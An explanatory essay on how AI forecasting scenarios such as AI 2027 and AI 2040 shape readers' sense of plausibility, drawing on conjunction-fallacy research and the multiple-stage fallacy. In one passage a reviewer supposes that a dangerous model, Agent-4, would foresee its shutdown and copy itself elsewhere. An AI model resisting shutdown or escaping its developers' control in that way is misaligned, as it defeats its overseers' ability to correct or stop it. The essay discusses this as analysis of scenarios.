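# How authors' preferences shape which AI futures seem plausible

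## What AI scenarios are and what "plausible" means

An AI scenario describes a connected sequence of events through which artificial intelligence and the world around it might develop over a stated period. AI laboratories, think tanks, governments, investors and critics of the industry all write such scenarios. Largely the same people wrote two of the best known, one as a prediction and the other as a recommendation.

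*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, gives its five authors' best guess at how superhuman AI would arrive. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, from the unreliable AI agents of mid-2025 to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes the outcomes as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and reports that millions of people read the scenario, including the US vice president.

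In July 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2040*, which describes a deal between the American and Chinese governments that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists six authors, four of whom also worked on the earlier scenario. They call the work "a recommendation, not a prediction", and think it "plausible enough to aim for".

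### Scenarios, forecasts and the kinds of scenario

A forecast is a claim about how likely an event is, or when it will happen, that someone can score afterwards. "There is a 40 percent chance that China and the United States will sign a treaty limiting AI training by the end of 2030" is a forecast. A scenario usually contains many such claims, mixed with material that no one could score. In its chapter on late 2025, for instance, *AI 2027* puts the training of an invented model, Agent-1, at 4 × 10^27 arithmetic operations, 200 times its figure for the real model GPT-4. An outsider can compare that number with the largest real training runs, but there is nothing real to compare with the private worries of an invented company's managers.

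The date in a scenario's title can also mislead readers about the forecast behind it. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to "AI 2027" explaining that 2027 had been their modal year for artificial general intelligence, the single year they thought most likely. Their median dates, which they thought it was as likely to arrive before as after, were somewhat later. So a reader who took the title to mean "probably by 2027" misread their forecast, and nothing in the story itself would have corrected the mistake.

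Scenarios are usually sorted by the question they address. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025), a review of 59 computing papers that use scenarios, describes a scheme that Börjeson and colleagues proposed in 2006. The scheme sorts scenarios by whether they address what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a given target.

A *predictive scenario* gives its authors' best guess at what will happen, as *AI 2027* does. An *exploratory scenario* is one of a set of contrasting futures, and its authors do not claim that any of them is likely. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, wrote such a set so that officials could test whether a policy held up across several futures. In one of the futures in CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, developers run out of high-quality training data, AI agents keep failing at long tasks, and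 businesses adopt the technology slowly. A *prescriptive scenario* (Börjeson calls it "normative") describes what its authors think should happen and is meant to show that it could. One example is *AI 2040*, which Scott Alexander, who had rewritten *AI 2027* in a livelier style, called a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

Real scenarios don't keep strictly to these kinds. *AI 2027* has two incompatible endings, which can't both be a best guess, and says it added the slowdown branch to depict a more hopeful outcome as well. *AI 2040* rests on a prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the two governments did nothing decisive. CFG tells policymakers that non-disruptive futures are unlikely, which is a vague judgement of likelihood. It is safer to ask which kind of claim each passage makes than to trust the label given to the whole scenario.

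The word "scenario" came into military planning from film. Leo Rosten, a humorist and screenwriter who also worked for the RAND Corporation, suggested it as a name for the hypothetical war stories of Herman Kahn, a RAND nuclear strategist. Hollywood had by then replaced the term with "screenplay". According to Spaniol and Rowland's *Defining scenario* (2018), Kahn reportedly liked the word "scenario" because it emphasized creating a story or myth more than forecasting.

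To find out whether planners after Kahn agree on what a scenario is, Spaniol and Rowland searched fifty years of literature for phrases such as "a scenario is" and counted the words in the 77 definitions they kept. "Possible" appears 26 times, "plausible" 19 times and "consistent" 16 times, while "probable" is not among the most frequent terms. They also found that scenarios are supposed to come in sets of meaningfully different alternatives. By that standard, a single predictive story with a fork near the end is barely a scenario. Such a story is still described as plausible, though, and that word needs some care.

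### Possible, plausible, probable

A future is possible if nothing we know rules it out. Its probability is a number between 0 and 1, and the probabilities of futures that exclude one another cannot add up to more than 1. Its plausibility is how readily people accept it as something that could happen, and several futures that exclude one another can all be plausible. For example, a reader can find it plausible that AI progress stalls before 2030, that a treaty holds it back, and that it runs out of control. But she would contradict herself if she called all three probable, in the sense of more likely than not, because their probabilities would add up to more than 1.

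Plausibility and probability can differ in simple cases too. In twenty tosses of a fair coin, a particular jumbled run of heads and tails has the same probability as twenty heads in a row, a little under one in a million, but most people find the jumbled run much easier to believe.

The philosopher Gina Schouten points out in *Perfectly Plausible* (2026) that the claim that something is plausible can be true even if the thing itself is false, and false even if the thing is true. She noticed this after someone remarked that there were plausibly more golfers in the United States than people in Australia. She takes "plausible" to describe what it would be reasonable to believe on partial information. If she is right, events cannot settle whether a scenario was plausible in the way they settle a forecast. If 2027 ended without superintelligence, a confident forecaster would lose points, but that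 would not show whether *AI 2027* was reasonable to take seriously in April 2025.

Scenario planners chose the word "plausible" deliberately. In the workshop method known as Intuitive Logics, participants pick the two most extreme outcomes they still find plausible, and the method's advocates avoid probability because they think it ties people to what has happened before. In *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, van der Helm (2006) complained that practitioners often use "probable", "possible" and "plausible" interchangeably, and thought they would understand the field's purpose better if they kept the terms apart. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, reviewed the history of both terms and argued against the idea that planners must choose between them. Urueña (2019), in *Understanding "plausibility"*, still found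 no consensus on what plausibility means or how to apply it.

"Plausible" has at least three senses. It can mean that something *could happen*. Wiek and colleagues (2013) use roughly this sense in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* when they ask for enough evidence to consider a scenario "occurrable", although requiring evidence is a stricter test than bare possibility. It can also mean that an account is *coherent*, with no contradictions and with each event giving a reason for the next. Or it can mean that something is *likely enough to plan for*. Spaniol and Rowland's paper on definitions combines the first two senses by putting "possible", "plausible" and "internally consistent" into a single category, "plausibly possible".

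Take one sentence: "It is plausible that the United States and China will agree to delay superintelligence until 2040."

| Sense of "plausible" | What the sentence asserts | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could happen | Nothing we know rules out such an agreement | An obstacle that neither government could get past |
| Hangs together | Someone can tell the story of the agreement without gaps | A contradiction, or a step that no one has a motive to take |
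| Likely enough to plan for | The chance justifies spending money and effort on it now | A very low estimate of the chance, or a very high cost of preparing |

The planning sense of "plausible" has no fixed probability attached. Preparing for an event makes sense when its probability times the benefit of having prepared exceeds the cost of preparing, so a one-in-twenty chance is enough if the benefit is more than twenty times the cost. *AI 2040* can therefore consistently call its plan "plausible enough to aim for" even though, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, its authors give the plan a 3 to 15 percent chance. But a reader who sees only the word "plausible" and takes it to mean "fairly likely" will think the plan more likely than its authors do.

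*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that bears on whether people hear "plausible" that way. The researchers recruited 264 graduates online, showed them simple or complex diagrams of the forces that drive COVID-19 deaths in England and house prices in the United Kingdom, and asked for a high and a low future value of each. One group had to give "probable" values, another "plausible" ones and a third "surprising" ones. Among people who saw a simple diagram, the average gap between high and low house prices was £66,000 for "probable", £100,000 for "plausible" and £174,000 for "surprising". Among those who saw a complex diagram, the gaps were £85,000, £83,000 and £213,000. So "plausible" widened the range of people's estimates a little beyond "probable" for house prices, and for deaths the researchers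 detected no difference between the two words.

In a final questionnaire about what "plausible" meant, people tended to group a compelling story, coherent causes and the absence of obstacles together, and to treat likelihood as separate. They seem to distinguish plausibility from likelihood when they think about the word, but mostly stop doing so when they give a number.

The experiment deserves only moderate weight, because the estimates of deaths varied so widely that it could have missed a modest difference, and because making up values is a different task from reading a long story about AI. Still, the result makes it credible that readers can think a scenario is likely when the writer meant that it could happen.

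### The argument about distortion

The suspicion that authors' preferences bend readers' sense of the future rests on an argument with four steps:

1. Adding detail to a future lowers its probability, because each added event is one more thing that has to happen, yet the detail can make people believe in that future more.
2. Authors choose the detail, and they choose it partly by the conventions of stories, which call for characters, turning points and an ending.
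3. The authors' wishes, and the interests of the institutions that employ or fund them, influence the choice.
4. Published scenarios therefore make some futures look more plausible than the evidence warrants.

The premise that authors choose what goes into a scenario is the least controversial, since no one can write down everything that might happen in a decade. Barnett and colleagues quote the futures scholar Cynthia Selin, who wrote in 2006 that scenarios are "always selective and political", even when their authors aim for objectivity. But selection alone does not show that authors' preferences shape which futures seem plausible, because an author could select well, readers could discount what they read, and scenarios that lean in opposite directions could offset one another.

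*Distortion* is the gap between how plausible a scenario seems to a reader and the probability that the evidence supports. Plausibility is not a number, so measuring the gap requires asking readers, after they finish the scenario, how likely they think the future it describes is, then subtracting the probability that the evidence supports. If readers say 30 percent and the evidence supports 10, the distortion is 20 percentage points. Distortion can also be negative. A soothing account of slow, manageable progress might lead readers to put the chance of a disaster at 2 percent when the evidence supports 10.

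For an event without precedent, such as the arrival of superintelligence, we can't easily measure how far readers' estimates are from the right probability, because we can't look that probability up and well-informed people disagree widely about it. Comparing groups of readers partly avoids this problem. If two similar groups start with the same evidence, read different stories and end up with different probabilities, then at least one group is wrong, whatever the right probability is.

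Showing that an author has a preference does not show that a scenario has distorted its readers' judgment. Suppose the evidence supports a 10 percent chance of some future. If a company that would profit from that future publishes a scenario about it, readers who know what the company sells may still put the chance at 10 percent, so the company's preference has caused no distortion. If a novelist with no stake in the matter writes a gripping version, her readers may put the chance at 30 percent, a distortion that no preference caused.

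Beliefs may also shape preferences. Someone who concludes from the evidence that advanced AI is dangerous may well take a job at an organisation that warns about it, and someone who concludes that it will cure diseases may join a laboratory. Their scenarios will then match their institutions' interests even if those interests had no effect on what they wrote.

We can't tell from an author's preference whether they will overstate or understate how likely a future is. Authors who dread a future might play it down because it is painful to believe, or play it up because they want governments to prevent it. Authors who long for one might exaggerate its chances out of hope, or dwell on the obstacles to raise money for removing them. A critic who accepts any of these as proof of bias can accuse every author of it without checking any probabilities. To show distortion, the critic has to compare what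 readers believed after reading with what the evidence supported. To attribute the distortion to the author's preference, the critic also has to show that the gap would have been smaller had the author wanted something else.

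## Why more detail makes a future less likely and easier to believe

That added detail lowers a future's probability is a theorem. Let A be the event that the United States and China sign a treaty on AI by 2030, and let B be the event that the treaty caps the size of training runs. Whenever A and B both happen, A happens. A could also happen without B, because the two governments could sign a treaty with no cap. So the probability of both can't exceed the probability of the treaty alone:

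P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Under the conjunction rule, the probability that two events A and B both happen is never higher than the probability that A happens. This holds for any two events, whether or not one causes the other, and the two probabilities are equal only if A has no chance of happening without B.

In a long story the losses mount up. Take a story with ten steps, each of which has an 80 percent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of getting through the first three steps is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. The chance of getting through all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. A reader who pauses at every step to ask whether it would probably come next will answer yes ten times, correctly each time, and still finish a story that has an 89 percent chance of going wrong somewhere. (Critics who multiply steps like this to dismiss a future can err in the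 other direction, for example by counting steps that the future doesn't need.)

Whether detail also makes people believe a future more is a question for psychology, and the answer is less tidy.

### Linda, and the forecasters in Istanbul

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested whether people respect the conjunction rule, which says that a combination can't be more probable than any of its parts. They described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a philosophy student. They then asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 percent of the students chose the feminist bank teller. This error is called the conjunction fallacy.

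Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probability by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist but not like a bank teller, so mentioning feminism improves the match. When the researchers dropped the sketch and described her only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone followed the rule.

A different experiment in the same paper comes closer to what scenario writers do, because the added detail was a motive. Students read about John P., a businessman with a conviction for smuggling, whom the police are investigating. Half of them ranked a list of possible findings by likelihood, including "Mr. P. killed one of his employees". For the other half, that finding became that he killed an employee to stop him talking to the police. The killing without a motive was ranked as more likely than Mr. P. being a drug addict by 23 percent of students, and the killing with a motive by 50 percent.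 He might have killed the man out of revenge or in self-defence, so naming one motive can only lower the probability. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive tended to make an event seem more likely when the motive was believable but not the first thing that came to mind.

They then turned to forecasts. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. Poland was then under martial law, so an invasion was easy to picture. The first group's estimates averaged 0.14 percent and the second group's averaged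 0.47 percent, more than three times as much. (Both figures are geometric means, which suit estimates spread over several orders of magnitude.) The same thing happened, less strongly, with a question about oil, and with a question about floods that the researchers had put to 245 students a few months earlier.

| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union suspend relations: 0.14% | Soviet Union invades Poland, and the suspension: 0.47% |
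| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and the fall: 0.36% |
| Students | Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | Californian earthquake causes a flood that drowns over 1,000: 3.1% |

Professionals rated a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break in US-Soviet relations as more likely than the break alone. Tversky and Kahneman suggested this was because it is more natural to ask how likely a break would be *if* the Soviet Union invaded than to ask how likely both events are together. The answer to the first question is high, and it pulls up the estimate for the second.

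Each forecaster judged only one version, so the contradiction is between the groups, and it doesn't show which group was wrong. The people who read about Poland may have been carried away by the story, or the others may have guessed too low because they overlooked a real danger there. Tversky and Kahneman allowed for both possibilities. A scenario can therefore lead readers to consider a cause they had neglected or to exaggerate its importance, but either way the forecasters' estimates depended on whether the question came with a story.

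I would not rely on the size of the effect. The forecasters answered on a nine-point scale on which 0.1 percent and 0.5 percent were neighbouring options, so a threefold difference is roughly one step. We also can't infer from an experiment about events with a chance of well under one percent whether a story could move someone from 10 percent to 30. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that scenarios can usefully stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but that using them as the main way to assess probabilities "can be highly misleading".

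### Did people misunderstand the question?

The best-known objection is that the students answered a different question from the one the researchers thought they were asking. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) argued in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* that listeners assume what a speaker tells them is relevant. If "probable" has its mathematical meaning, the sketch of Linda is irrelevant, because "feminist bank teller" can't be more probable than "bank teller" whatever Linda is like. A cooperative listener therefore takes "probable" to mean something that makes the sketch relevant, such as "credible" or "plausible".

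To see which meaning people had in mind, they gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom broke the rule. They then asked the students to explain the word "probability", as used in the problem, to an imaginary person with limited German. Only seven of the 39 explanations were mathematical. When the students picked from a list of meanings instead, they most often chose "possibility", "conceivability", "plausibility" and "reasonableness".

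In another study, with 90 students in Salzburg, some rated how typical Linda was of each category before judging probability. The rating task gave the sketch a purpose, so the students had less reason to reinterpret "probable". The share who broke the rule fell from 88 percent to 59 percent, and among students who were thinking aloud it fell from 82 percent to 27 percent. When Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 20 students how many of 200 women like Linda fit each description, none broke the rule. Across the studies they reviewed, a median of 87 percent of people broke it when ranking probabilities and 17 percent when estimating frequencies. They attributed a little under half of that gap to the difference between ranking and estimating, and argued that "frequency" has fewer meanings than "probability".

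If they are right, the students reasoned well, but the problem remains for AI scenarios. A reader who takes "how likely is this?" to mean "how believable is this?" and later treats her answer as a probability when she votes or chooses a career will be using the wrong number, even if her reading of the question was sensible.

The wording can't explain everything either, because people made a similar error on a question that contained neither "probability" nor "and". Tversky and Kahneman offered students a bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones. The experimenters would roll it 20 times, and students would win $25 if their chosen sequence turned up. One choice was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, but it has a greater share of green and so looks more typical of the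 die. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 percent bet on the longer sequence.

### What happened when the two sides worked together

Hertwig and Kahneman then designed experiments together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers collecting the data and settling disputes. In the resulting paper, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), each student judged how many of 100 people like Linda fit one description, so no one judged both the bank tellers and the feminist bank tellers.

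Hertwig thought that people might read "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone who is either, as in "we invited friends and colleagues." In an earlier study of his, 30 percent of the students who read a similar phrase asked, unprompted, which meaning he intended. He proposed the clumsier phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" to rule out the wrong reading, and predicted that this wording would make the effect disappear. Kahneman predicted that the effect would remain.

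Hertwig and Kahneman were each right in some of the experiments. In the first, students also judged one unrelated category, high school teachers, and the effect appeared with both phrases. In the second, they judged no other category, and it appeared only with Hertwig's ambiguous "and". In the third, they also ranked and estimated five other categories, and it appeared with both phrases. The two men agreed that people who are implicitly comparing one category with another are more likely to make the error. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that people overrode their intuition under some of the conditions tested.

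Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues registered a plan to repeat the study, then ran it online with 1,032 people (*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, 2021). They left out the extra categories, so their version was closest to the experiment in which Hertwig's phrase had removed the effect, but this time the phrase did not remove it. The table gives the average estimates for Linda in all four experiments.

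| Experiment | Bank tellers | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001, one other category | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2001, no other category | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 2001, five other categories | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| 2021, no other category | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

The replication failed with a second character, James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family. People estimated how many of 100 men like him were Republicans, or both Republicans and artists. The 2001 experiments sometimes found the effect for James. In 2021 the average estimate was 18.4 for Republicans and 15.2 for Republicans who are also artists, which is consistent with the rule. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication of the 2001 study and classes the outcome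 as mixed.

One likely reason for the difference is that James's description gives people less reason to make the error. In the replication, people thought feminists were six times as common as bank tellers among women like Linda, but artists only twice as common as Republicans among men like James. Mellers and colleagues had suspected something similar. If this explanation is right, detail raises belief most when the bare claim sounds odd and the added detail sounds natural. Many AI scenarios seem to me to fit this pattern. "Humans lose control of the planet by 2030" sounds odd on its own, while a race between two companies, a theft by spies and a president who wants to beat China all sound familiar.

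Hertwig still distrusted comparisons between separate groups, which can produce absurd results. If the rating scale is vague enough, one group can rate 9 as a larger number than another group rates 221. This is less of a problem when people answer in percentages or in numbers of women, because those units mean the same thing to everyone. Separate groups are also closer to ordinary life, as Tversky and Kahneman argued. People who read a scenario almost never see the bare outcome beside it, and without that comparison, training may not help much. Doctoral students in decision science ranked the statements about Linda much as undergraduates did. Training made a clear difference only in a plainer test, in which Tversky and Kahneman asked 64 social science graduate students who had taken several statistics courses to rate the two statements directly. Of those students, 36 percent broke the rule.

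### Imagining an outcome, for readers and for writers

Detail also helps people picture an event, and picturing it can be enough to make it seem more likely. People who judge an event likely because it is easy to imagine are using the simulation heuristic. For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked some students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined Carter winning thought it more likely than those who had imagined Ford winning, though neither group had learned anything new about the candidates. Carroll's explanation was that a recently imagined event comes to mind more easily, and that people take this ease as a sign of likelihood.

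Imagining an outcome can also affect behaviour. In 1982 Gregory and colleagues had homeowners imagine enjoying the benefits of cable television, and these homeowners were later more likely to subscribe.

In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler (1991) reviewed studies in which people explain or imagine a possibility, and concluded that doing so makes them more confident that it is true. Unlike Carroll, he proposed that to explain how something could happen, people temporarily assume that it does, then judge how well that assumption fits what they know. Any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true should therefore raise their confidence in it.

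If a future seems likelier because it is easy to imagine, a gripping story should mislead more than a dull one. If Koehler is right, a dry policy memo that opens with "suppose that AI companies automate their own research by 2028" should also raise its readers' confidence, even without characters or suspense. We can't tell from this how large the effect would be for AI. Carroll's students were judging a contest between two candidates they already knew a good deal about. Readers have much less to go on when they judge the arrival of superintelligence, so I expect them to be at least as easy to sway.

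Writers spend far longer with a scenario than its readers do, and its detail can persuade them too. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published by the organisation behind *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project, warns in a footnote that authors may come to think a concrete scenario more probable than it is, because a future they have worked out "in painstaking detail" is easier to picture than the ones they haven't written about. The main text adds that writers may grow more confident while remaining confused about the parts they glossed over, and that perhaps the biggest risk is anchoring on one scenario, because even a best guess may not be very likely.

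One team defends writing scenarios in detail on the grounds that it also exposes mistakes. While drafting a plan in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, the team noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking that both sides comply, and that much of this technology didn't exist. So they added an earlier crash programme to the story to develop it.

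By the conjunction rule, if the draft had said only that the two governments reach an agreement, adding a crash programme could not have made it more probable, because "they reach an agreement" already covers the cases with and without a programme. But a draft in which they reach a robust agreement with no means of checking it is a different, less likely story. Replacing a bad detail with a better one can make a story more probable, whereas adding a detail and keeping the rest can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged.

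An author who has done this repair work well has a more coherent story and a stronger feeling that it will happen. That feeling is partly justified, but he can't tell from the process how much of it is. So the project's advice to write many scenarios, and to favour policies that would also work in other plausible worlds, seems to me the minimum.

### The likeliest path is not a typical one

Even if an author avoids all of these errors and always writes down the event most likely to come next, the finished story can still be unrepresentative. A researcher made this objection in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) publishes as his own view. MIRI is a nonprofit that has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone. The researcher shares the scenario's central fear, and in his own most likely timeline humans lose control in 2028.

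The reviewer objects to the method. He says the team went step by step, choosing the most plausible next event each time. Building projects planned this way suffer from the planning fallacy, because the plan assumes each stage will go normally and then something goes wrong with one of them. A president might impose tariffs on chips, a war might begin over Taiwan, or the head of a crucial company might turn out to be a criminal. Each of these is unlikely in any given month, so a writer who always picks the most likely next event leaves them all out. Some surprises would speed AI up, but he thinks none could speed it up as much as strict regulation or a collapse of civilisation would slow it down.

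In an invented example, a project has ten stages, and each independently takes either two months, with probability 60 percent, or six months, with probability 40 percent. A writer who always chooses the likeliest next event describes ten two-month stages, so the project finishes in 20 months. That story is more probable than any other single sequence, but its probability is only 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent.

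| Slow stages | Total time | Possible sequences | Chance of each sequence | Chance of this total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 months | 1 | 0.60% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 24 months | 10 | 0.40% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 28 months | 45 | 0.27% | 12.1% |
| 3 | 32 months | 120 | 0.18% | 21.5% |
| 4 | 36 months | 210 | 0.12% | 25.1% |
| 5 | 40 months | 252 | 0.08% | 20.1% |
| 6 or more | 44 to 60 months | 386 | 0.05% or less | 16.6% |

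The median total is 36 months, almost twice as long as in the most likely story. Any particular sequence with four slow stages is only a fifth as likely as the sequence with none, but there are 210 such sequences, and together they have a 25 percent chance.

The reviewer sees the same pattern in *AI 2027*, where humans lose control around the end of 2027. He accepts this as the most likely single story but puts the median at about 2030 or 2031. He doubts that anyone on the team expected events to move as fast as the story does. Consistent with this, Kokotajlo and colleagues later noted that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians were later. The reviewer also predicted that the scenario would look too fast in hindsight, because some unlikely event it left out would have happened.

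The example illustrates the method but does not settle the timing of *AI 2027*, because it assumes that the stages are independent. If a single cause made all ten stages fast or all ten slow, there would be a 60 percent chance of finishing in 20 months, and the most likely story would also be the median one. The stages in *AI 2027* are linked somewhat like this, because AI agents that speed up research in one stage help to shorten the next. The stronger these links are, the smaller the gap between the most likely story and the median one.

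The method can also overestimate how long a project will take. If each of the ten stages took six months with probability 60 percent and two months otherwise, a writer who chose the most likely duration at each step would describe a project lasting 60 months, although the median is 44. A sceptic who thinks disappointment is the most likely outcome at each point, and so writes ten in a row, makes the same mistake in the other direction.

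Adding surprises to the story doesn't solve the problem. A version of *AI 2027* with a terrorist attack and a market crash would be more realistic in including disruptions, as the reviewer points out, but less likely to happen as written, because those two events are improbable. A smooth story can go wrong in many ways, and a writer can show only a few of them.

### Can one story stand for a family of futures?

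The natural defence of a detailed scenario is that no sensible reader takes the details literally. On this view, the scenario stands for all the futures that resemble it, so their combined probability is the one that matters. The reviewer reads *AI 2027* in much this way. He thinks its numerical forecasts are the best part and the story is an "intuitive handle" on them.

A detailed story can be right about the outcome even when some of its details are wrong. A story about one project with four slow stages has a 0.12 percent chance of being right in every detail, but it is right about how long the project takes in 25 percent of cases. Detail also makes a forecast more informative, and a scenario with everything doubtful removed would contain very little. Tversky and Kahneman observed that a forecast of 6 to 9 percent inflation can be more useful than a forecast of 3 to 12 percent, although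 the wider range is more likely to contain the answer.

But the defence holds only if the author says which details define the family. If the ten steps at 80 percent each are independent, an outcome that needs all ten gives the family an 11 percent chance. If the outcome needs only three and the other seven only illustrate it, the family has a 51 percent chance. Readers can't tell which is the case, because the scenario reads the same either way. The AI Futures Project concedes that a scenario doesn't make clear which of its details are "load-bearing", meaning that the conclusion depends on them, and suggests adding footnotes and supplements.

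One way to test whether a detail matters is to change it and see whether the conclusion survives. In *AI 2027*, China steals the AI model Agent-2 in early 2027. The reviewer doubts that China would have done so by then, but thinks that signs of China nationalising its AI laboratories would provoke much the same American reaction. He therefore concludes that the theft hardly matters to the overall story.

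The "slowdown" ending holds up less well. In it, the company catches a dangerous model, Agent-4, and shuts it down before it can escape. The reviewer objects that a model of that ability would have foreseen the shutdown and copied itself elsewhere. If he is right, the hopeful ending fails, because nothing else in the story would have the same effect as the shutdown. An author who wants that ending to represent hopeful futures in general has to show that things could still go well without this piece of luck.

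The story also has to be typical of its family in the respect that readers will use. The 20-month project accurately shows the stages that projects in its family go through, but it is faster than 99.4 percent of the projects that complete all ten. It would help a reader learn what happens but mislead one who is planning a budget. Similarly, *AI 2027* could fairly represent futures in which automated AI research ends in a loss of control and still be a poor guide to the year in which that happens.

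Finally, the author has to settle all of this before events unfold. Otherwise, a determined defender could widen the family of scenarios to include whatever happens. For example, if companies automate their research in 2031 but humans stay in control, the defender could count the automation as a success and say the rest was only illustration.

A short statement could meet these demands. With invented numbers, it might read: "We give a 40 percent chance that AI companies automate most of their own research by the end of 2030, and a 50 percent chance that, if they do, humans lose control within five years. Together, that is 20 percent. The company, the theft and the months are illustrations, and our median date is two years later than the one in the story. If no rival were close behind the leading company, we would think this outcome less likely." The figures are specific enough for a critic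 to dispute, and a reader would know that the authors think the outcome will probably not happen.

Even when authors present their story as one example from a family of similar futures and give that family a probability, this corrects the logic more reliably than it corrects the reader's impression. If they give the family a 20 percent chance and write one story from it, the other 80 percent has no story. If the simulation heuristic works as the AI Futures Project fears, those unwritten futures will seem less likely than they are, to the authors as well as to everyone else.

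## How splitting a future into steps can make it look too unlikely

The conjunction rule also gives critics an easy way to dismiss a future. A critic lists the things that must happen first, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies. Ten steps at 70 percent each come to 0.7^10, or 2.8 percent. Few people would object to 70 percent for any one step, and the critic can lower the total further by adding steps.

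That multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that whether one happens makes no difference to the chances of the others. When they aren't independent, each probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose the first of ten steps has a 70 percent chance of happening, and each later step has a 95 percent chance if all the earlier ones happen. The chance that all ten happen is 0.7 × 0.95^9, or about 44 percent.

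Two forecasters could reach these totals while agreeing on the probability of each step considered separately. In the second calculation, each step could still have a 70 percent chance as seen from today. For the second step, that would require a 95 percent chance if the first step happens and about a 12 percent chance if it doesn't. The forecasters would disagree only about how the steps depend on one another, yet one total is sixteen times the other.

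### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, named this error in March 2016 in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, from an early "free-for-all" to the convention. He gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance at each, which multiplies to at most about 2 percent overall.

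By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged the late stages by picturing the Trump of August 2015, when he should have pictured a candidate who had been winning for months. This is hard even for someone who knows to do it, because imagining a surprising event changes our beliefs less than experiencing it does.

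The example shows less about Silver's original forecast. Replacing his 25 percent for the last two stages with the markets' 74 percent raises his total only from 1.6 to 4.6 percent. *Multiple stage fallacy*, the Alignment Forum's wiki entry, acknowledges that a low probability may have been reasonable in advance, and calls the fallacy "purported".

Yudkowsky also warned that people treat steps as necessary when there are ways around them, and that they prefer middling probabilities. With enough steps, that preference alone can push the overall probability towards zero, even if readers choose the numbers themselves. He added that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more steps.

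Alarming arguments can make the same mistake. In *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue between two invented characters, a pessimist claims that two dozen things will change once AI grows too strong for humans to correct, and that nobody gets two dozen things right on the first try. The optimist replies that if something with a true 90 percent chance is split into 24 steps, a listener who gives each step 95 percent, which already sounds bold, ends up at 29 percent. To get back to 90 percent, the listener would have to give every step 99.6 percent.

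The optimist adds that the same reasoning could have "proved" that AI would never make pictures people enjoy, by treating hands, birds and colour combinations as skills a program had to master separately, with a chance of failing at each. But these problems weren't independent, and AI now makes such pictures.

### When many things really do have to go right

One reader of the dialogue jokingly proposed a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the formula for multiplying conditional probabilities is false. The formula is a theorem, and some futures do need many things to go right. A treaty that delays superintelligence for a decade needs governments to agree, to find ways of checking on one another, and to keep complying through changes of leadership. Multiplying the conditional probabilities of these steps is the right way to find the chance that they all happen, and *AI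 2040* gives its own plan low odds.

Conditioning can also lower the later probabilities. The same reader pointed out that if a team has fixed problems A, B and C only after each appeared, we should think it less likely to prevent problem D.

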